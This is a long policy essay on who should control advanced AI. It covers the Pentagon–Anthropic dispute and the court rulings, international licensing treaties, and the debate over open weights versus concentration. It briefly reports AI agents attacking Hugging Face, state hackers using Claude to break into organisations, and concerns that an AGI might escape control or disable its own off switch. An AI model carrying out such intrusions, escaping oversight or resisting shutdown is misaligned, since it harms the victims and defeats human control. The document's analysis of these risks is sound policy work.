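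The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a rival may be unable to tell a decisive training run from an ordinary one, and might attack too early or too late. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few weeks. Still, the warning seriously weakens the argument that a national project would make the United States safe merely by putting it ahead. It also applies to private developers. China would have much the same reason to sabotage OpenAI or Anthropic if either got far enough ahead to make it fear an American monopoly on superintelligence.

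Forethought, a research organisation, compared one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and found it unclear whether merging them would reduce racing. Merging would end the race among Western companies, but it could alarm China into racing harder. The merged project might gain a longer lead by pooling computing power, or its lead might shrink because it no longer had competitors close behind.

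The effect on security is uncertain for similar reasons. A single project would have fewer sites to defend and more help from the intelligence services, but it would also attract more determined spies. Governments could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

Forethought's answer was much firmer on concentration of power. When several projects have similar systems, each can notice and resist misuse by the others, and they compete to sell access to everyone else. A single project would have no such rivals, and outsiders might have only weaker AI to check what it was doing. Forethought leaned against centralising for this reason, while allowing that it might happen anyway. Its argument depends on the projects remaining roughly equal. If AI research sped up so much that one company left the others behind, starting with several projects would give little protection.

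### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

A government may want the final say over what an AI project's models do even if it doesn't own the project. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, had looser terms than the commercial version. Anthropic allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under these terms without treating them as a security risk. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. These facts were undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions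 for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In emails to Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could do with information about Americans, so a use could be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

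Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the ban on these uses would not have blocked anything the Pentagon planned to do at the time. The two sides were arguing about who would decide if those plans changed, or if they disagreed over whether a programme counted as mass surveillance.

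On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

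Amodei refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

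### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government used two laws. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

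Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. Section 3252, the law at issue, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but objected to the penalties it imposed on Anthropic.

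Much of her reasoning depended on what Anthropic could actually do to Claude. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its usage policy there by technical means. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

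The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law covers "any person", not only an adversary, who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in the plain sense of the word, whatever the motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas therefore saw the manipulation as a "certainty", not merely a risk.

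The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Pentagon had failed to follow the law's procedures before excluding the company, but that the court called this a harmless error.

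Both rulings can stand because the statutes define the risk differently. But under the majority's reading, nearly every frontier model is "manipulated", because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao also stressed that AI is unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a fair reason to worry about any model in a weapon, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

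As more specific evidence, the majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved them. In one case, which also appears in the California record, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. A commander could still reasonably worry about a refusal at a worse moment. The question is whether testing and a change of supplier would have addressed that worry.

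On 13 October Anthropic asked the court for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches almost every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

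Two days later, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

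### Military policy and the right to refuse

The Pentagon's side argues that a private company should not set military policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government, compared with fifteen for Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system on which the armed forces depend. If suppliers kept that control, an army with five AI suppliers could have to follow five sets of rules that voters had not approved.

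In Michael's account of the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Most people would be alarmed if a general had to phone a company during an attack. Lin, however, saw the offer as a way to relax the limits in an emergency, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. Amodei had written that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

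Michael has since described the dispute more broadly. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management software, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in its petition that it had agreed to drop every restriction except its two bans, or with RedState's report that it permitted weapons development.

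Anthropic's supporters argue that a state should not punish a firm for refusing to help with surveillance. They included former military leaders, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Losing a contract is a normal result of refusing its terms, but losing every customer that works with the military is a much harsher penalty, and other companies will remember it when the Pentagon asks them for something they dislike. Companies' refusals matter more as AI takes over work from officials and soldiers who could once have refused to do it.

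One can accept both arguments if the Pentagon has other suppliers. The Pentagon can set military policy and buy from companies that accept its terms, and Anthropic can decline without being treated as an enemy. This compromise might fail with AGI. If only one company had the system, the Pentagon would have to accept that company's limits, do without AGI, or force the company to supply it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government might choose force.

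The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, criticizes Congress for leaving the rule on AI surveillance to contract talks. Michael and Amodei had to negotiate by email whether Claude could help monitor Americans. A different chief executive might have conceded, and Anthropic could concede in its next contract. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is no more secure, because it is an internal directive that a secretary can rewrite.

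The group's criticism is a reason for a legislature, rather than the executive, to make these decisions. Congress could ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and require that a human decide before a weapon kills. Such laws would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and "all lawful uses" would no longer include what Anthropic refused to do.

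## The case for public consent and international control

Congress can bind the Pentagon and every American company, but most of the people AGI would affect can't vote for Congress. If a system trained in California escaped its developer's control, it could harm people in Nigeria as easily as people in California. Supporters of public and international control start from the principle that people who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether to take it. Political philosophers call a broader version the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it.

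Taken literally, that principle would give the whole world a vote on almost everything, since even American interest rates affect borrowers in Brazil. A more workable version covers only grave risks that are hard to reverse and that people can't avoid. AGI fits that description. Even a Kenyan farmer who never uses a chatbot would have to live in a world with AGI.

Even the narrower version provides no way to settle a disagreement. Billions of people will never agree unanimously, and refusing to build AGI would also harm people, such as patients who might have been cured sooner.

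### Whether to build AGI, and how to use it

A company can ask the public how its AI should behave without asking whether to build it. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023), an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, argues that the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, reason that citizens of a democracy govern as equals, so a choice that could remake their economy and politics belongs to them and not to a few company boards. People who debate guardrails skip that choice because they assume somebody will build the system. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can hold a technology back, but the comparison is weak. Cloning people promised little profit and no military advantage, so no country feared falling behind.

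If the public did choose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want close democratic oversight of private developers and a "public option", meaning a well-funded AI programme run purely in the public interest. They expect that people would hand a highly capable AGI one task of government after another until it set society's priorities, and that human overseers would fail to use the controls they had. On this view, a single vote is not enough, and people must be able to withdraw their consent later.

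Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign and research group, thinks people should not build AGI yet. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes closing the "Gates" to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of those qualities and stays under human control. For example, medical researchers would get powerful tools, but nobody would build a data centre full of artificial researchers to replace them.

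Aguirre's main argument is that waiting is safer than rushing. If AGI can be made safe, people can build it later and almost everyone will still benefit, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. He admits that some cures would come later and calls this a real drawback. It grows more serious the longer the wait, because people who die in the meantime get nothing from AGI.

On 22 October 2025, FLI published a statement on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,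 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Under the second condition, even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would need the public's agreement, which a safety regulator would not normally require. But the statement doesn't specify which country's public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or whether a poll could replace a vote.

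Some people also want the public to own AGI, often arguing that AI systems learn from the accumulated work of humanity and should therefore belong to everyone. That is a better argument for sharing the income than for any particular way of making decisions. Aguirre suggests government developers under democratic oversight, non-profit developers, and a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies with tax receipts and pay dividends to citizens. A fund with a small stake would give citizens money but no say over a release. A public developer could decide what it builds but couldn't stop a private company from building something else.

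### What Americans tell pollsters

Three surveys have asked Americans who should be in charge of advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by RAND, a research organisation. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) presents a survey that FLI released. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll.

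| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | Whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI | "None of the above" came first; most people who chose an actual option picked a multinational or public-private partnership |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three; AI companies came fourth |
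| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%; about one in ten wanted no regulation |

The results depend heavily on which options people were given. Fox News reported no figure for an international body, and the industry narrowly came first in its survey. When the other two surveys offered international options, many people chose them. The wording of RAND's question also matters, because someone who wants companies to operate AI and a government to regulate them has no obvious answer to choose.

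Support for international control may be fragile too. In RAND's survey, 72 per cent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to prefer the US government or private firms, while people who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to prefer a multinational partnership. A politician could probably turn some supporters of a treaty against it by presenting it as a concession to China.

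In a survey of Americans released by FLI, 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, claimed that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure appears to count everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were unsure or content to leave the matter to normal business.

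Later polls had similar results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82 per cent of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it can be controlled. The institute campaigns on AI policy, so its choice of questions calls for some caution. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published in September, found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But when given four options on pace, only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found more support for slowing development than for stopping it.

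These polls are good evidence that most Americans don't want developers to decide alone. They are much weaker evidence for a prohibition, and they cover only one country.

### When developers ask the public

Several developers have tried to find out what the public wants from their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting list and compared it with a model trained on the company's own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

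OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting public views. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It then changed some passages where the two differed. Meta and Stanford University held a forum in 2023 in which about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users.

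These exercises did affect AI systems, but the changes Anthropic and OpenAI reported were to the models' behaviour. The participants did not vote on whether to build a model or when to release it. If Halden, the imaginary company, asked a thousand people whether its model should give legal advice, it might learn something useful and still launch the model on the date it had already chosen. Lazar and Pascal make this point by distinguishing democratic inputs from democratic control, since a company that invites input also decides which questions are open.

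A citizens' assembly can choose its questions more freely if a government runs it. Organisers select members by lottery, give them time with experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 people this way to give non-binding advice on European AI policy. An assembly could delay a release only if a legislature gave it that power, for example by forbidding a regulator to approve a model before the assembly had reported.

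### A treaty body that licenses development

If one country let its citizens reject AGI, a developer could build it in another. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre lists four ways an AGI race can end: an agreement or outside force stops it; one competitor wins and stops the others; the competitors destroy one another's ability to continue; or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks all but the first would probably end in war or with AI in control. This forecast explains why he considers national consent insufficient.

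One way to stop a race is a treaty with an agency to enforce it. It could work as follows:

1. Governments agree on a threshold, probably an amount of computing power, above which training a model requires a licence.
2. They register the specialised chips needed for such training, starting at the few factories that make the most advanced ones, and track the data centres that buy them.
3. A developer submits its safety evidence, and the agency grants or refuses a licence. Under a cap, it refuses every application above a fixed limit.
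4. Inspectors visit data centres and check that the chips are doing what the developer declared.
5. If a developer or country cheats, the other members cut off its supply of chips or impose trade sanctions.

Sargent and colleagues describe an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would keep a register of approved operators and require systems in use to send live technical reports. Aguirre also proposes building security mechanisms into AI chips.

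Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, proposes an even stricter system in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*. He wants audits to run continuously because an AGI that could rewrite its own code might change soon after an inspection. A failed audit would trigger an automatic off switch, or the treaty would authorise Interpol to freeze the system. He also stipulates that an AGI must be unable to disable its own off switch, but this requirement does not specify how to achieve it. Aguirre hopes that engineers will one day prove such properties mathematically, but says this is now possible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

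### A jointly owned project on the model of Intelsat

Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought, the research organisation that leaned against a single Western project, examined a precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite network. Members bought shares and voted in proportion to them. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with about 61 per cent and managed the system. Intelsat bought satellites from contractors, sold capacity on them and returned the revenue to its members. A permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied each member's shares to its use of the network and limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board.

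Governments would start an AGI project on this model by contributing money and chips in return for shares. Existing developers would train the system under contract. A board with weighted votes would decide when to begin training and when to deploy the system, and the largest member could not approve either step alone. Members could use the system but not copy its weights. Several governments might each hold part of the key needed to unlock the weights. Members would also have to agree not to run rival projects, or the joint project would become another competitor.

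Intelsat shows that a country with a technological lead may agree to share ownership of a valuable system. But the United States had a practical reason to share, because international satellite calls needed a ground station at the other end, and foreign governments controlled the stations on their territory. AGI would not need foreign ground stations, but America's partners do have some leverage, since the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan and the machines that make them from the Netherlands.

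Intelsat is a weaker precedent for co-operation between rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out and helped to found a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might see a project owned by the United States and its allies as much like a better-funded American national project.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States and the Soviet Union had already failed to agree on joint control of a dangerous technology. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

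The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and negotiate controls afterwards. The veto would stay. Neither side could accept the other's order. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own atomic programme while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

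An AGI treaty would have the same timing problem if the leading country kept its strongest models while others submitted to inspection. Some checks would be easier than in 1946, because a very large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide, and only a few factories can make its chips. But a finished model is a file, and inspectors could not find it the way they might find a uranium plant. Better training methods would also let developers do more with fewer chips, so the threshold for a licence would have to keep falling. Countries might also fear that inspectors would steal the technology they came to check.

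The veto is harder to deal with. If a powerful member can block penalties, the agency can't restrain it, but without a veto the member may refuse to join. Automatic penalties are a partial solution. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. An AI treaty could similarly stop chip deliveries to an accused country, though this would have little effect on a country that made its own chips.

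After Baruch's plan failed, governments still agreed to weaker international controls on nuclear technology. They founded the IAEA in 1957 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. They accepted inspections without giving an international body ownership of nuclear materials, and five countries kept their weapons. A similar agreement for AGI would be easier to reach than one like Baruch's, but it would leave a few governments with control that supporters of public consent want to share more widely.

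### Where the talks stand

Governments have so far agreed to talk, but not to adopt either design. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay on the same theme in September. On 23 September he and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on AI's dangers (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all*, 2026), but the briefing put no obligation on any government.

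The United States and China went slightly further after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day described the dialogue simply as an AI dialogue. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack if an AI system broke into foreign computers, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

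The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel assesses evidence but can't prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. It could still help establish whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. The FLI statement makes that agreement a condition for lifting its proposed ban.

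### Can a world body be quick, representative and safe?

Glenn estimates that governments may need ten or twenty years, or longer, to create and ratify an AGI treaty. Amodei and others expect very powerful systems much sooner, so a full treaty could easily arrive too late. A narrower treaty might take less time. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks, though years of unsuccessful talks and the Cuban missile crisis had come first. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An early AI treaty could likewise cover only the largest training runs and leave smaller ones for later.

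Speed would add little legitimacy if the negotiating governments didn't represent their people. China's leaders would negotiate for 1.4 billion people who never elected them. Votes in proportion to investment, as in Intelsat, would favour rich countries, while one vote per country would give Tuvalu as much say as India. A global assembly chosen by lottery would represent people better, but no government has to obey one. An undemocratic government can still be a useful check on a rival, so the case for international control is stronger as protection against domination than as a form of popular consent.

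Another doubt is whether ordinary people know enough to decide. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) at the University of Maryland tested this by giving 3,610 registered voters briefings and arguments for and against each proposal, all reviewed by experts on both sides. After reading them, voters still favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. CISSM, a research centre at the university, reports that in a later survey using the same method, 74 per cent supported a treaty against autonomous weapons with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. These results suggest that people can still support international control after hearing the case against it.

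Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI wanted stronger regulation, while those who knew least were the most willing to let technology companies decide. This evidence is less convincing because the knowledge test gave credit for answering that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who were already worried about AI would tend to score higher. The firm got a different result when it used other measures of familiarity. Among people who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group it listed.

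The most serious danger is that a world body could become the single controller it was meant to prevent. Aguirre argues that no existing institution could develop AGI without inviting attack, for much the same reasons Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give against a national project. That objection applies much more to a joint project than to a licensing agency, which never has to possess the model. A joint project could divide control of the weights among several governments, but those governments might agree to use AGI against everyone else.

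A licensing agency could also gain too much power if it needed AGI to do its work. In one of Glenn's scenarios, only an AGI can keep up with other AGIs, so the UN agency gets one of its own to help govern them. The agency would then decide who could build AGIs, be able to shut them down, and operate one itself.

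## The case for wide access, and the reply that concentration is safer

An agency that licensed every AGI and ran one of its own would have no equal to check it. Supporters of wide access don't want anyone to be in that position, whether a company, a president or the UN. They would let many people and institutions have strong AI, so that the public doesn't have to trust any one of them with all of it.

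How much protection wide access gives depends on who has the weights. If Halden, the imaginary company, sells access to its model over the internet, it can immediately cut off a newspaper that prints something it dislikes. A newspaper that runs its own copy can keep using it whatever Halden or a government decides. The government order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June could not have disabled copies on private machines. Open models may also give poorer countries access to strong AI.

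### Why many holders might be safer than one

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI but was writing for himself, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence. He is responding partly to an essay in which Amodei suggested, with much uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people. Barak thinks such a system would be much like a benevolent dictator, and he objects to it even if its values are good. He also objects to giving that role to a government or a safety-conscious company. In his view, the United States has thrived for 250 years because its institutions check one another, so it has not had to rely on its presidents being exceptionally virtuous.

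Barak takes the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s as his example to follow. Many people on the left had come to hate computers, which were then huge machines they associated with large companies and the military. The hobbyists wanted small, cheap ones that anybody could own, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak admits that AI is moving the other way, because stronger models need bigger data centres, but he argues that people and legislators can still choose to give up some efficiency and safety for autonomy. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks concentration is inevitable, but it leaves open how to share a system that only a few companies can afford to train.

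Barak is also wary of using danger to justify central control. Soviet spies did operate in the United States during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. He thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case.

Companies that publish their models' weights make a similar argument. In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's release of its Llama models, arguing in part that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check criminals. A year later, writing about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

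Zuckerberg's argument about computing power also shows a limit of open weights. The same model is far more useful to someone with a data centre than to someone with a laptop, because a data centre can run thousands of copies at once. That advantage helps a government stop a criminal, but it would also help the government against a newspaper or an opposition party. A balance of power therefore requires several organisations with large amounts of computing power, as well as many people with copies of the model.

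### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Wide access gives criminals the model too, but Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that access often helps defenders more than attackers. The owner of a computer system can use the model to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. If developers train models to refuse this work, defenders lose a useful tool, while a determined attacker can train their own model.

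Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a developer can make a model that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal a password. Email filters and secure browsers can still stop the theft, whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the materials and equipment an attacker has to obtain.

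Restricting access has its own dangers. If most businesses relied on one approved model, a single flaw in it would expose all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread from computer to computer in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the strongest systems closely. A country that relied on keeping AI scarce might also neglect its other defences and be badly exposed when somebody stole the weights.

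In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor offer a precedent for wide access. For years, anybody has been able to download programs that search software for flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders paid for much of the programs' development and made them part of ordinary security work. But on the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved.

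They also argue that restrictions would fail because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that nuclear controls depend on. Controls on advanced chips would do little to restrict a finished model once it was in circulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and to remain under human control. They concede that open releases and more competition might make matters worse if AI became a superintelligence that people could not control. For now, they would cautiously pursue both and be ready to change course.

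A critic can reject their forecast and still agree with much of their policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that if AI is unusually dangerous, slowing defenders while attackers get stronger is an even worse mistake. But it also says the United States and the West should keep control of AI's direction, which supports equipping friendly defenders but not necessarily giving everyone the weights.

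### Harm and defence since 2025

Evidence on how much harm open models have caused is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 that researchers knew very little about how attackers use AI, and that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, which tend to cover unusual events.

Several serious incidents have involved closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Keeping the weights private did not prevent either attack, but it let Anthropic notice the first one and close the accounts, which nobody could have done if the group had been running an open model on its own machines.

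Open models have clearly helped offenders make images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, has reported since 2023 that offenders make them with openly available generators on their own computers, where no company can refuse the request. It counted 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, though the count also includes videos made with closed tools.

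The evidence on larger dangers is more reassuring. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models. However, the tested model is now more than a year old, and each stronger release would need a new test.

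Defenders have made gains in software security. In a competition that ended in August 2025, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. The finalists agreed to publish their systems. But some of the largest gains in 2026 came from restricted access, including Anthropic's early release of Mythos to a few partners. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, the partners would have had no head start.

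Finding a flaw also helps only if someone installs the fix. A large software company may install it within days, while a hospital with old equipment may take months. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies face a real risk, and that existing programmes for sharing AI with defenders are not enough to protect them. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but expect open models to catch up within months.

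Biology may favour attackers more than software does. An engineered virus would copy itself, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered. Even the unusually fast Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first approvals in Western countries.

### The argument for concentrated control

In 2026 two writers on AI safety debated what would happen if powerful AI obeyed only one person or a small group. One of them argued that the fewer people control the first AGI, the safer everyone else will be. His argument has five steps:

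1. The first AGIs will probably follow instructions and not act on values of their own, so power will belong to whoever gives the instructions.
2. Their users could have them invent new weapons or build stronger AI. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, whereas an AGI could keep increasing its owner's power.
3. If many people had AGI, one vicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe, especially if striking first gave a large advantage.
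4. To prevent this, somebody would have to monitor everyone, and the people in charge of the monitoring would have the concentrated power that supporters of wide access want to avoid.
5. A ruler whose power was completely secure would have little reason to be cruel and would probably become a better person over time.

He limits the argument to AI that could threaten the whole world. He thinks today's open models, and perhaps the next generation, make the world safer, so he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the near future. He admits that deciding when open release has become too dangerous will be a judgement call, and he expects the leaders of the AI race to make it. He also favours concentration because more AGI projects mean more chances for someone to build a system that escapes human control. Without that danger, he would be undecided between concentration and wide access.

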